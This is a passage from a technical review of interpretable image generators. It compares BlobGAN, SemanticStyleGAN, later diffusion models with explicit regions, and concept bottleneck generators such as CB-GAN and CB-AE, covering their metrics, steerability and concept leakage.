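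A blob's ellipse therefore seems to determine an object's outline only loosely. Part of the shortfall may come from other windows or paintings in the same room, because the measure counts every pixel of the class. Small objects also lose overlap quickly when they shift by a few pixels. There is no equivalent of the locality ratio that Li and colleagues used for faces, so it is not known how much of the rest of the room changes when one blob moves.

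BlobGAN preserved layouts better than StyleGAN2 when the whole room's style changed, with 63.6% of pixels keeping their class compared with 55.3% in StyleGAN2. Image quality was nearly the same (FID 5.06 against 5.04).

### What blobs cost in image quality

Epstein and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on the same photographs as BlobGAN, for the same number of steps. Besides FID, they report precision, which measures how realistic the samples are, and recall, which measures how much of the variety of real photographs the samples cover.

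| Rooms | FID, StyleGAN2 | FID, BlobGAN | Precision, StyleGAN2 | Precision, BlobGAN | Recall, StyleGAN2 | Recall, BlobGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 3.85 | 3.43 | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.449 | 0.446 |
| Conference rooms | 6.21 | 6.94 | 0.548 | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.449 |
| Kitchens, living and dining rooms | 4.63 | 4.41 | 0.601 | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.466 |

The FID improved by 11% and 5% on two datasets and worsened by 12% on the third, so readable layouts didn't consistently reduce image quality. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blobs, though, because Epstein and colleagues also widened the generator's other layers by 50% to make up for two blocks they had removed, and the layout network holds 21.3 million of the bedroom model's 57.2 million parameters.

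The BlobGAN paper suggests that the model's bedrooms are more realistic but less varied because blobs cannot represent strangely arranged rooms. This explanation looks weak because the differences in precision and recall are tiny for bedrooms and reversed on the combined set, where BlobGAN's images are more varied and less realistic.

### SemanticStyleGAN: one generator for each part

*SemanticStyleGAN* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a list of named parts, such as hair. Each part has its own small network, called a local generator, and its own latent code, divided into a shape code and a texture code. All the parts share a base code for coarse structure such as pose. A user can therefore replace the hair's codes without changing those of the other parts.

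A local generator works on a 64-by-64 grid. At every position it outputs a feature vector and a single number, the pseudo-depth $d_k$. The weight of part $k$ at that position is

$$m_k = \frac{e^{d_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{d_{k'}}}$$

The part with the largest pseudo-depth gets the most weight. If hair has a pseudo-depth of 2, skin 1 and the background 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the parts isn't fixed, as it is in BlobGAN's numbered layers, so hair can cover the skin at one position and lie behind it at another. Glasses are an exception because the skin remains visible through them. Shi and colleagues combine the opaque parts first and then add the glasses on top.

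A final network turns the weighted sum of feature vectors into an image and a segmentation mask that records which part occupies each pixel. The discriminator receives both. If the "nose" generator drew an eye, the image might look real, but the image and mask together would not match the labelled photographs. Training therefore ties each generator to a named part, but it requires photographs with masks. Shi and colleagues used 28,000 faces from CelebAMask-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs with masks.

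They also trained StyleGAN2 and SemanticGAN, an earlier model that generates an image with its mask, on the same faces at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Generator | Training uses masks | Separate parts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | no | no | 4.45 |
| SemanticGAN | yes | no | 18.54 |
| SemanticGAN with the new discriminator | yes | no | 7.50 |
| SemanticStyleGAN | yes | yes | 6.42 |

SemanticStyleGAN's FID is 44% higher than StyleGAN2's, but the third row suggests that the separate parts did not cause the increase. Learning masks along with images raised the FID to 7.50, and replacing the single generator with local ones then lowered it. The evidence is mixed, though, because that replacement also lowered the Inception Score, an older measure for which higher is better, from 3.51 to 3.21. At 512 by 512 pixels, SemanticStyleGAN's FID was only 12% higher than StyleGAN2's (7.22 against 6.47).

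For the editing test, Shi and colleagues used InterFaceGAN, a post-hoc method that finds a direction in the latent space for an attribute by training a linear classifier on labelled images. They edited smiles, baldness, beards and fringes in 1,000 photographs. In SemanticStyleGAN, they changed only the codes for the relevant part, such as the hair for baldness. According to their curves, SemanticStyleGAN changed fewer pixels than StyleGAN2 for the same gain in the attribute. SemanticStyleGAN's baldness edit stopped once all the hair had gone, while StyleGAN2's baldness score kept rising because the face also got older.

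Some of this advantage comes from the person who chose the relevant part. No one could make the same choice for StyleGAN2, which has no separate codes for parts. The two generators also differed in resolution and training data. Still, the design is meant to let people restrict edits in this way.

### Where the two designs break

BlobGAN fixes the number of blobs before training but doesn't specify what each one represents. Epstein and colleagues used 10 for bedrooms, 20 for conference rooms and 45 for the combined set. With too few blobs, the model cannot separate objects. Using 20 blobs for bedrooms instead of 10 made the results harder to interpret and worsened the FID from 3.43 to 3.73. The training photographs need no labels, but someone has to find out afterwards which blob draws the bed. SemanticStyleGAN avoids that step by naming the parts in advance, but it needs thousands of photographs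 in which those parts have been outlined.

Neither design guarantees one region per object. In the combined model, a single blob draws the chairs around a table, so a user apparently cannot move one chair separately. Small objects, such as lamps on desks, also tend not to get their own blob. SemanticStyleGAN would have a related problem with a picture of two people, because it has only one part for each class, such as "hair".

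Edits can also change more than intended. In BlobGAN, a blob's features mix with those of the background at its edge, and swapping styles produced artefacts there until Epstein and colleagues added a special blending step. In SemanticStyleGAN, the shared base code controls some of the expression and hair as well as the pose, and a shape code can alter the beard. On fashion photographs, changing the background sometimes changed the hair colour. Shi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the coarse 16-by-16 map the final network uses for blending, because heads are small in those pictures.

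Each model's regions describe only the category of image it was trained on. Epstein and colleagues could rearrange real photographs by searching for matching blobs, but they tested the bedroom model only on photographs of bedrooms. Shi and colleagues adapted their face model to cartoons and painted portraits without new masks, and it kept its local control, but these are still faces with the same parts. Shi and colleagues concede that their method would not scale to scenes with many classes, because each class needs its own generator.

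BlobGAN also has no real depth. In *BlobGAN-3D*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that its front-to-back order depends only on how the blobs are numbered, and that a bed pushed into the distance stays the same size. They replace the ellipses with ellipsoids in three-dimensional space and sort them by distance from the camera. The network did not learn these distances well from photographs alone, so they corrected them with a separate, pretrained depth estimator.

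### Regions in diffusion models

Diffusion models gave researchers a new reason to want explicit regions. *Image Editing As Programs with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that models editing images from written instructions did well when the layout stayed the same, but much worse when they had to add, delete, move or resize an object.

Most diffusion models with regions take the layout as an input. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Dense Blob Representations* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses ellipses, each set by five numbers (two for the centre, two radii and an angle). It replaces BlobGAN's learned vector for each ellipse with a sentence, such as a description of a wooden chair. A user or a language model provides the ellipses and the sentences. BlobGEN, the paper's system, adds layers to Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model. In these layers, each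 point of the image can take information only from the descriptions of the ellipses that cover it. Removing this restriction lowered the overlap between the requested ellipses and the generated objects from 0.48 to 0.44 and barely changed the FID.

BlobGEN's FID was 8.61 and Stable Diffusion's was 10.40. But BlobGEN receives a description and location for each object, while Stable Diffusion receives only a prompt, so the difference doesn't show that readable structure improves images in general. When GPT-4 planned layouts for prompts about spatial relations, 90% of the plans were correct, but an object detector judged only 80% of the images correct. In at least a tenth of the cases, a person could have read a correct plan and received an image that the detector judged wrong. Nie and colleagues also report that some edits failed, and even successful edits left the other regions only mostly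 unchanged. BlobGEN keeps Stable Diffusion's original layers, which still pass information across the whole image.

BlobGAN's opacity layering itself returned in the work of Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BlobCtrl*. They fit ellipses to object masks in 1.86 million training samples and then pretend that each object has just moved there from a random place. The model learns to redraw the object at its true position and fill the gap at the invented one. (As printed, their opacity formula omits the size term $s$, so no blob could be more than half opaque.)

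Objects moved by BlobCtrl scored 87.8 for similarity to the original, measured with the vision network DINO, against 82.4 for the best competitor. The position error was 6.3 against 6.7. BlobCtrl also had the lowest FID, 102.8 against 145.3, but the benchmark has only 100 images, far too few for a reliable FID. The model handles one object per pass, so rearranging a room takes several passes.

In 2026, the standard approach was still to have the user supply the layout, whereas BlobGAN's layout network generated one from random numbers. *TOGBench* (2026) describes layout-to-image generation as giving a diffusion model a set of placed objects along with the prompt, and its own test model takes them as filled boxes coloured by class. *OccluRank* (2026) adds a rank to each object to control which one is in front. In these systems, the diffusion model's internal features remain as hard to interpret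 as before.

A smaller group of diffusion models does learn the regions. They use "slots", vectors that compete for parts of a photograph until each, ideally, describes one object. *Compositional Video Synthesis by Temporal Object-Centric Learning* (2025) lists four such image models and extends the method to video. Like BlobGAN, these models learn without object labels, but they use an encoder to extract the slots from an existing photograph. Users can then make a new scene by recombining slots from existing scenes.

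The slots often fail to separate objects. Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*, found that one slot may mix several objects, or several slots may share one object. All the slots together could reproduce a scene, while a single slot produced a distorted image. One cause is that each point's weights over the slots must add up to one, so a point that matches none of four slots may still give each a quarter of its weight. Nguyen and colleagues add 77 empty slots to absorb this weight. If all 81 slots scored equally, each real slot's share would fall to 1/81, or about 1.2%. Together with a loss that penalises mismatched slots, the empty slots raised a measure of agreement with true object outlines by 6.1% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

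*Mise-en-Scène* (2026) drops the explicit list. A diffusion model arranges the elements of a graphic design, such as pictures and text, while it generates the design. On a benchmark of layered designs, its results were closer in perceived quality to the reference designs than those of a language model that plans boxes first. However, users have no coordinates to read or change before the draft appears.

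## Training with a layer of named concepts: concept bottleneck generative models

A layout of regions can specify where a mouth goes in a face, but not whether it is smiling. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) reserve one layer of the generator for concepts such as smiling. They choose the concepts before training and use labelled images to tie each one to its own part of the layer. The labels supply information that, by Locatello and colleagues' theorem, a method cannot get from images alone.

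The idea comes from the concept bottleneck classifiers of Koh and colleagues, which compute their answer from only the predicted concepts. A generator needs more information, because no practical list of concepts describes everything in a photograph of a face. The generators therefore have an unlabelled channel alongside the named concepts.

### Two embeddings for each concept

In Koh and colleagues' classifiers, each concept is a single number. Ismail and colleagues give each concept a vector, following the concept embedding models that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2022. The layer receives a vector $h$ from the earlier part of the generator. For each concept $i$, a small network turns $h$ into two embeddings, $w_i^+$ for the state in which the concept is present and $w_i^-$ for the state in which it is absent. A second network takes both embeddings and predicts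 the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present. The layer then mixes the two:

$$w_i = \hat c_i\, w_i^+ + (1 - \hat c_i)\, w_i^-$$

Another network turns $h$ into an unlabelled embedding, $w_{k+1}$, to represent whatever the $k$ named concepts leave out. The layer joins all $k+1$ vectors end to end, and the rest of the generator computes the image from them.

To intervene, a user replaces the predicted probability with another one. Suppose the embeddings for "smiling" are $(2, 0)$ when present and $(0, 1)$ when absent, and the network predicts a probability of 0.1. The mixture is

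$$0.1 \times (2, 0) + 0.9 \times (0, 1) = (0.2,\ 0.9)$$

Raising the probability to 1 moves the mixture to $(2, 0)$. The other concepts' vectors and the unlabelled vector don't change, and the later layers run again on the changed input.

The network computes the two embeddings from $h$ for each image, so the vector for "smiling" can differ from face to face. This lets the generator draw different smiles, but the vector can also carry information that has nothing to do with smiling.

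Yes-or-no concepts are the main case, but the layer can also handle concepts with several values or a continuous range. For a concept with several exclusive values, such as hair colour, it has one embedding per value, and the probabilities of the values add up to one. A continuous concept gets a single embedding and a number between 0 and 1.

### The three losses and the position of the layer

Training minimises the sum

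$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss of the generator in question. $L_{\text{con}}$, the concept loss, is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the labels. If a face is labelled as smiling, a prediction of 0.9 costs $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30.

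The orthogonality loss, $L_{\text{orth}}$, is meant to keep the named concepts out of the unlabelled channel. If that channel also contained the smile, the later layers could draw the mouth from it and ignore the intervention. For each image, the loss is the average size of the cosine similarity between the unlabelled embedding and the concept embeddings:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|\frac{w_i \cdot w_{k+1}}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_{k+1} \rVert}\right|$$

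The orthogonality loss is zero when the unlabelled embedding is perpendicular to all the named concept embeddings. Nothing pushes the named concepts apart from one another. Ismail and colleagues contrast this with GlanceNets, an earlier VAE with a concept layer, which is also trained to separate the concepts.

The layer's position depends on the type of generator. In a VAE, it is the first layer of the decoder. In a GAN, its output becomes the generator's input. In StyleGAN, it comes right after the small network that converts the latent code, so every later layer receives the concepts.

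GANs need a further change because an ordinary GAN trains on random codes, which have no labels for concepts such as smiling. Ismail and colleagues add an encoder, as in a VAE, that maps each labelled photograph to a code. The layer can then learn to predict the photograph's labels from that code.

Most diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. The concept layer comes after the middle block, where the grid is coarsest. A U-Net also has skip connections, which carry feature maps directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so information can reach the image without passing through the concept "bottleneck".

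### The steerability test

Ismail and colleagues measured how often an intervention produces the wanted concept. They trained a classifier for each concept on real images and required at least 98% accuracy on held-out images. They then generated images from random codes until they had 1,000 codes whose images did not contain the concept, according to the classifier. They switched the concept on for each of these codes and generated the image again. Steerability is the share of the new images in which the classifier detects the concept.

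The baselines were conditional generators, which take the desired concepts as an extra input. They included two conditional GANs, CGAN and ACGAN, and a conditional VAE, CVAE. The diffusion baselines were classifier guidance, which uses the gradient of a separate classifier to steer each step, and classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's noise predictions with and without the label. The face concepts came from CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, and the bird concepts came from the CUB dataset, which Koh and colleagues also used.

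| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 5.4% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| ACGAN | 18.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| GAN with concept layer (CB-GAN) | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Diffusion, classifier guidance | 2.1% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Diffusion with concept layer | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| CVAE | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
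| VAE with concept layer | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

Models with the concept layer gave the best result in every comparison. On CelebA with 8 concepts, CB-GAN reached 25.6% and the best conditional GAN reached 9.2%. With all 40 concepts, CB-GAN fell slightly to 23.1%, while the best conditional GAN fell to 2.9%. Ismail and colleagues report improvements of up to ten times. Against the best competitor of the same type, the largest improvement in the table is about nine times (VAEs on birds) and the smallest is 1.15 times (GANs on birds).

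Even so, most interventions failed. CB-GAN failed to produce the wanted concept in about three quarters of attempts on faces, and the diffusion model with a concept layer failed in about six out of seven.

These scores are low compared with what random chance would give. The 8 face concepts are the most balanced in CelebA, so each appears in roughly half of the faces. If a generator reproduced those frequencies, a user could get a given concept about half of the time by discarding the image and generating a new random face. A user who asks for a smile wants the same person smiling, but the test would also count a different smiling person as a success, because it does not check whether the rest of the image stays the same.

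The other comparison is with a version of CB-GAN trained without the concept loss, so that nothing ties an embedding to its label. Its steerability was still 11.0%, presumably because almost any change to the layer sometimes changes a classifier's prediction. CGAN and ACGAN scored lower than this on the same faces. Either they were poorly trained or the test puts conditional generators at some disadvantage, so CB-GAN's margin over them is less impressive than it looks.

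Success rates also varied widely between concepts. CB-GAN succeeded in 53.7% of attempts to switch on "male", but only 25.8% for "smiling", 9.8% for "high cheekbones" and 8.2% for "mouth open". ACGAN did better on the last two, with 11.8% and 13.5%. When Ismail and colleagues changed three concepts at once, CB-GAN led ACGAN by 31.0% to 25.0%, but with five, ACGAN led by 55.0% to 36.0%. They don't explain why the conditional GANs improve so much as the number of requested concepts grows. The diffusion model and the VAE with concept layers stayed ahead of their competitors throughout.

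In a smaller experiment, Ismail and colleagues generated 50 faces with the concept-layer VAE, changed "male" and "smiling", and judged by eye whether the images matched. They found a correspondence of 87%, whereas the same type of generator had scored 14.3% for "male" and 19.4% for "smiling" in the steerability test. Part of the gap may arise because the steerability test uses only images that lack the concept at first, while some of the 50 random faces may already have had it. From the description of the experiment, the judges also seem to have known what each image was supposed to show, so I would trust the larger steerability test more.

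### Image quality and the role of the unlabelled channel

Ismail and colleagues compared the image quality of each generator with and without the layer, keeping the architecture, resolution and preprocessing the same. They computed each FID from 40,000 generated images.

| Images | Generator | FID without the layer | FID with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | StyleGAN2 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
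| CelebA, 64 × 64 | Diffusion | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | VAE | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| CUB birds, 128 × 128 | StyleGAN2 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

None of the differences exceeds 2.5%, and they could easily be chance. By comparison, Li and colleagues' fine-tuning raised StyleGAN's FID by 46%. Oddly, the plain VAE scores better than StyleGAN2, although VAEs usually produce blurrier images. The paper doesn't comment on this.

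The layer reduces image quality only slightly, probably because it constrains the generator so little. The unlabelled channel can carry everything that the concepts omit, and when Ismail and colleagues removed it from CB-GAN, the FID rose to 44.1. They give no FID for the complete CB-GAN, so the size of the increase is unknown, but they describe it as a large degradation. Image quality therefore depends heavily on the unlabelled channel, which people cannot interpret.

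Removing the channel also lowered steerability on the 8 face concepts from 25.6% to 16.5%, probably because the concept embeddings then had to represent the rest of the face as well. Removing the orthogonality loss lowered steerability to 19.9%, and removing the concept loss lowered it to 11.0%.

Labelling the training images is the main practical burden. Ismail and colleagues found that CB-GAN was as steerable with labels for only about 20% of the images as with labels for all of them. They leave out the concept loss for the unlabelled images.

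### Larger images, more concepts and faulty labels

To test the design at a larger scale, Ismail and colleagues added the layer to StyleGAN2 and trained it on the 70,000 faces of FFHQ at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with 8 concepts. They also trained a diffusion model at 256 by 256 pixels on a selection from LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web. This model's 155 concepts were artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters. They then fine-tuned it on 15,500 images, 100 for each concept. The whole process took 240 hours of computation on V100 graphics processors.

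In the published pictures, the faces change expression and the scenes change style while the subject stays recognisable. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the layer does not affect quality at this scale, but they report neither FID nor steerability for these two runs. A few selected pictures can show that an intervention sometimes works, but they cannot show how often. Anyone with a finished generator would also have to train again. CB-AE, a later design, avoids this by attaching the concept layer after training.

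The concept layer also helps find faults in the training data. When Ismail and colleagues trained models on random labels, concept accuracy on validation images stayed at chance, so the problem was visible during training. In a second experiment, they swapped the labels of the painters Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh, and added 1,000 pictures of cups of water labelled as empty. Switching on "Thomas Kinkade" then produced images in the style of Van Gogh, and switching on "empty" produced cups that were not empty. A person could have noticed the wrong style from the images alone, but the predicted probabilities also showed which concepts the model associated with the images, which pointed to the faulty labels.

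### Leakage: what else a concept's vector may carry

The concept loss rewards an embedding for containing the concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this is a basic flaw of the approach. At the extreme, the component for "smiling" could encode the whole input and still predict the smile perfectly. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". It makes the label incomplete, and intervening on the smile may change something else too.

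Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage in classifiers, including concept embedding models, the kind that Ismail and colleagues adapted. In one test, the task was to name an object's shape in rendered scenes from the Shapes3D dataset. The scene's orientation was not one of the concepts and was irrelevant to the task. The researchers trained small networks to predict the orientation from the true concepts, with and without the contents of the concept layer, and calculated how much of the uncertainty the layer removed. An ordinary network's layer removed 43%, a concept embedding layer 41%, and the simpler bottleneck of Koh and colleagues 21%. On a second set of scenes, MPI3D, the concept embedding layer retained more information about an irrelevant position than the ordinary network did (16% compared with 11%).

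Leakage was much smaller on bird photographs, where all three kinds of layer removed about 4% of the uncertainty about attributes outside the concept list. Ismail and colleagues name leakage as a limitation but report no comparable measurement.

The orthogonality loss does not rule leakage out, because perpendicular vectors can contain the same information. Suppose hair length is 1 for short hair and 3 for long hair, and the layer produces these embeddings:

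| Face | Embedding for "smiling" | Unlabelled embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Long hair | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

The cosine similarity is zero for both faces, so the orthogonality loss is also zero, even though either vector alone is enough to tell the length of the hair. This happens because cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors within one image, while shared information depends on how the vectors vary across images.

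The loss can also miss leakage in simpler ways. If the "smiling" embedding contains hair length and the unlabelled embedding does not, the two share nothing for the loss to penalise. Information could also leak between two named concepts, which the loss never compares. If the "mouth open" embedding still indicates a closed, unsmiling mouth after a user switches on "smiling", the later layers may still produce an unsmiling mouth. This could explain some of the failed interventions, though Ismail and colleagues did not test it.

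#### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues propose to make each component predictable from its concept's label. They add a penalty for the difference between the component that the network computes from an image, $z_j$, and the one expected from the label $c_j$ alone:

$$\gamma \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\big\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the expected value is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Both distributions are normal with a variance of 1, so the penalty for one component is half the squared distance between its mean and the expected value.

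Suppose two smiling faces have components with means of 2 and 4. Both are clearly on the smiling side, so the concept loss is low, but the difference between them could encode hair length. Each mean is 1 away from 3, so each face adds a penalty of $(1)^2/2 = 0.5$. The penalty is zero only when both means are 3, and then the component no longer distinguishes the two faces. The random noise in the component also makes small remaining differences hard to use.

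On the two sets of rendered scenes, the penalty removed all measurable information about the irrelevant factors. It was less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the layer of an ordinary network reduced uncertainty about the omitted attributes by 19.8%, and with the strongest penalty the layer still reduced it by 17.6%.

The penalty can lower accuracy, because classifiers use the leaked information. On MPI3D, where the concepts do not determine the object's shape, accuracy fell from 100% to 92.7% with the weakest penalty and 24.9% with the strongest. On birds, it rose from 77.4% to 78.3% with the weakest but fell to 73.5% with the strongest. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected the models' concepts by hand, the models with the penalty generally improved, whereas correcting many concepts in ordinary concept bottlenecks sometimes increased the error.

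A generator would need somewhere else to put the information that the penalty removes. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a component for this as future work, and the unlabelled channel of Ismail and colleagues already provides one. In a combined design, the "smiling" component would be nearly the same for every smiling face, and the unlabelled channel would carry the differences between smiles. But the penalty would not stop that channel from encoding whether the face is smiling, so the design would need a second constraint.

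### Counterfactual faces

A counterfactual image is a photograph altered just enough to change a classifier's decision. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) produce such images with a concept layer in the middle of a U-Net. Ismail and colleagues had put a concept bottleneck there two years earlier. Oueslati and colleagues explain that design in their background section, but describe their own method as the first to do this, to the best of their knowledge.

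The method compresses a photograph, adds a moderate amount of noise and removes the noise again with one concept changed, for example from not smiling to smiling. At every step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the changed concepts $c'$ and once with the concepts that it infers itself. The method exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon = (1 + w)\,\varepsilon(c') - w\,\varepsilon(\text{inferred})$$

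The main comparison uses $w = 3$, so predictions of 0.5 and 0.4 give $4 \times 0.5 - 3 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. A mask restricts the edit to positions that strongly affect the predicted concept, and the method pulls the rest of the image back towards the original.

Oueslati and colleagues tested this on CelebA against L-DVCE, a diffusion method guided by a separate classifier. Their edits changed the pixels 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of the results, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE. Their edits changed the classifier's decision in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, so the abstract's claim to match or improve on earlier success rates is slightly overstated.

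The 97.9% success rate is far above the 13.8% that Ismail and colleagues measured for their diffusion model. Much of the gap may come from the exaggeration step, but the two tests also use different images and classifiers. Oueslati and colleagues report no results for a version without the concept layer, so it is unclear how much the layer itself contributes.

The method added a beard to a woman's face in only 1.3% of attempts, compared with 74.8% for L-DVCE, whose beards often looked pasted on. Oueslati and colleagues regard the low rate as a strength, because bearded women are very rare in CelebA and the model keeps to what is typical. For a user who wants control, however, it is a failure. The result also shows that a named concept may not be independent of the others. This matters in medicine, the application Oueslati and colleagues have in mind, because a doctor may well ask about a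 rare combination of features.

### The extension to language models

Two years after their paper on image generators, Ismail, Adebayo and other researchers at the company Guide Labs applied the concept layer to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with more than 33,000 named concepts, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its concept layer splits the model's internal vector into a sum of known concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder, which makes it possible to compute exactly how much each contributes to the score of a predicted word. By the company's own measurements, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The training also addresses leakage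 more directly than the 2024 design. During part of training, the model receives the true concepts instead of its own predictions, which reduces the chance that other information leaks into them. A penalty on covariance, which measures whether two vectors vary together across many inputs, replaces cosine similarity. It would detect the shared hair length in the example above, but it can miss relationships that are not linear.

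## Adding a concept layer to a finished generator: CB-AE and the concept controller

Ismail and colleagues' concept layer requires training a generator with it on labelled photographs. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, leave a finished generator unchanged and train only a small network attached to it. They propose two versions. The concept-bottleneck autoencoder, or CB-AE, goes inside the generator, so that every image passes through a layer of concepts. The concept controller sits beside the generator, predicts an image's concepts and helps to change them.

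### An autoencoder in the middle of the generator

Kulkarni and colleagues cut the trained generator in two. The first part, $g_1$, turns noise into internal features $w$, and the second, $g_2$, turns $w$ into an image. Both parts keep their weights. Between them, CB-AE adds an encoder $E$, which compresses $w$ into a short vector $c$, and a decoder $D$, which expands $c$ into an approximation of $w$. The image changes from $x = g_2(w)$ to

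$$x' = g_2\big(D(E(w))\big)$$

For each yes-or-no concept, $c$ holds two scores, such as one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling". Scores of 2 and −1 correspond to a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.95$ that the face is smiling. Another 40 unlabeled entries hold whatever information the concepts leave out. With eight concepts, $c$ has $16 + 40 = 56$ entries.

To remove the smile, a user swaps the two scores, so that "smiling" gets −1 and "not smiling" gets 2. The user then doesn't have to guess how far to move a score, and the scores stay in the range the decoder normally receives.

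### Three kinds of loss

Training uses generated images instead of photographs, and a separate model $M$ supplies the concept labels for each image. The reconstruction losses are the squared differences between $w$ and its approximation and between $x$ and $x'$. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between the encoder's scores and the labels from $M$.

Neither of these trains the decoder to respond when someone changes a score. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore add two intervention losses. During training, they swap the scores of a randomly chosen concept, generate the new image, and change the same concept in the original labels to get a target. The first loss measures how far $M$'s concept predictions for the new image are from this target. The second does the same for the encoder's predictions from the new features.

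Suppose $M$ labels a face "female, not smiling, mouth closed" and training swaps the smile label, making the target "female, smiling, mouth closed". The loss would penalize an image of a smiling man, but not one of a different woman smiling with her mouth closed, because it covers only the listed concepts.

The unlabelled entries stay the same during a swap. If the decoder used them to produce the smile, the new image would keep its old expression and the first intervention loss would be high. This loss is a more direct safeguard than the orthogonality loss of Ismail and colleagues, because it checks the image itself. The unlabelled entries can still contain information about the smile, as long as the decoder ignores it.

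In an experiment on a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ, adding both intervention losses raised steerability from 6.5% to 20.6%. Adding only one gave 10.0% or 13.0%, depending on which was used. The FID also rose, from 9.88 to 12.82. The absolute steerability figures are low because these runs used the least reliable source of labels, but they show that reconstructing the features well is not enough to make the concept scores useful as controls.

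### Steering by gradient steps

A second kind of intervention does not use the decoder. It searches for a small change $\delta$ to the features that makes the encoder predict the wanted concepts $c^*$:

$$w^* = w + \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\big[-L_c(E(w+\delta),\, c^*)\big]$$

$L_c$ is the concept loss, and $\epsilon = 0.1$ is the most that any entry of $w$ may change. The search takes 50 steps, each moving the entries up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The result, $w^*$, goes straight to $g_2$.

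Steering images this way does not require a decoder, so the concept controller is just a concept predictor trained with the concept loss alone. An unedited image is exactly the one the original generator would have made.

The search comes from adversarial attacks, which change a classifier's answer through alterations too small for people to notice. It works because many small changes add up. Suppose $w$ has 512 entries and each contributes to the smile score with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every entry by 0.1 in the right direction raises the score by $512 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 5.12$, which raises the predicted probability of a smile from 8% to 93%, whether or not the face smiles.

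### Labels without labelled photographs

Kulkarni and colleagues list training without labelled real images as an advantage of both methods. However, their main results use a supervised classifier as $M$, which has to be trained on labelled images. The labelling work is still necessary, although someone else may already have done it.

They also tried CLIP and TIP. CLIP rates how well a text fits an image and needs only the concepts' names. TIP is a version of CLIP adjusted with 128 labelled photographs. Concept accuracy in the table is the share of CB-AE's predictions that match those of a separate classifier.

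| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Steerability, swapped scores | Steerability, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.3% | 20.6% | 29.2% |
| TIP | 76.1% | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| Supervised classifier | 86.0% | 40.3% | 61.7% |

Replacing the classifier with CLIP halves the success rate, so the strongest results and the freedom from labelled photographs do not come together.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a likely reason. They studied classifiers, not generators, and asked when a concept layer added to a finished network learns the intended concepts. Random mistakes in the labels do little harm because they cancel out. Systematic mistakes do not. For a linear concept layer, the condition for learning the right concept despite the mistakes is

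$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

where $\tilde c$ is the supplied label, $c^*$ the true one and $f(x)$ the network's activations. Suppose one activation is 1 for faces with make-up and −1 for the rest, and the labeller wrongly calls some made-up faces "smiling" but makes no other mistakes. The average product is then positive, and the layer learns to treat make-up as part of a smile.

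Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of coloured shapes whose true concepts they knew. A layer trained on labels with 25% random errors predicted 98% of the concepts correctly, compared with 56% for a layer trained on labels from CLIP. The final classifier on top of the CLIP-trained layer still reached 99%, because it had learned to decode the faulty concepts. CLIP learned from natural images, so it probably does better on faces than on these shapes, and CB-AE's encoder is not linear. Still, the drop from 86% to 67% in CB-AE's concept accuracy is consistent with these results.

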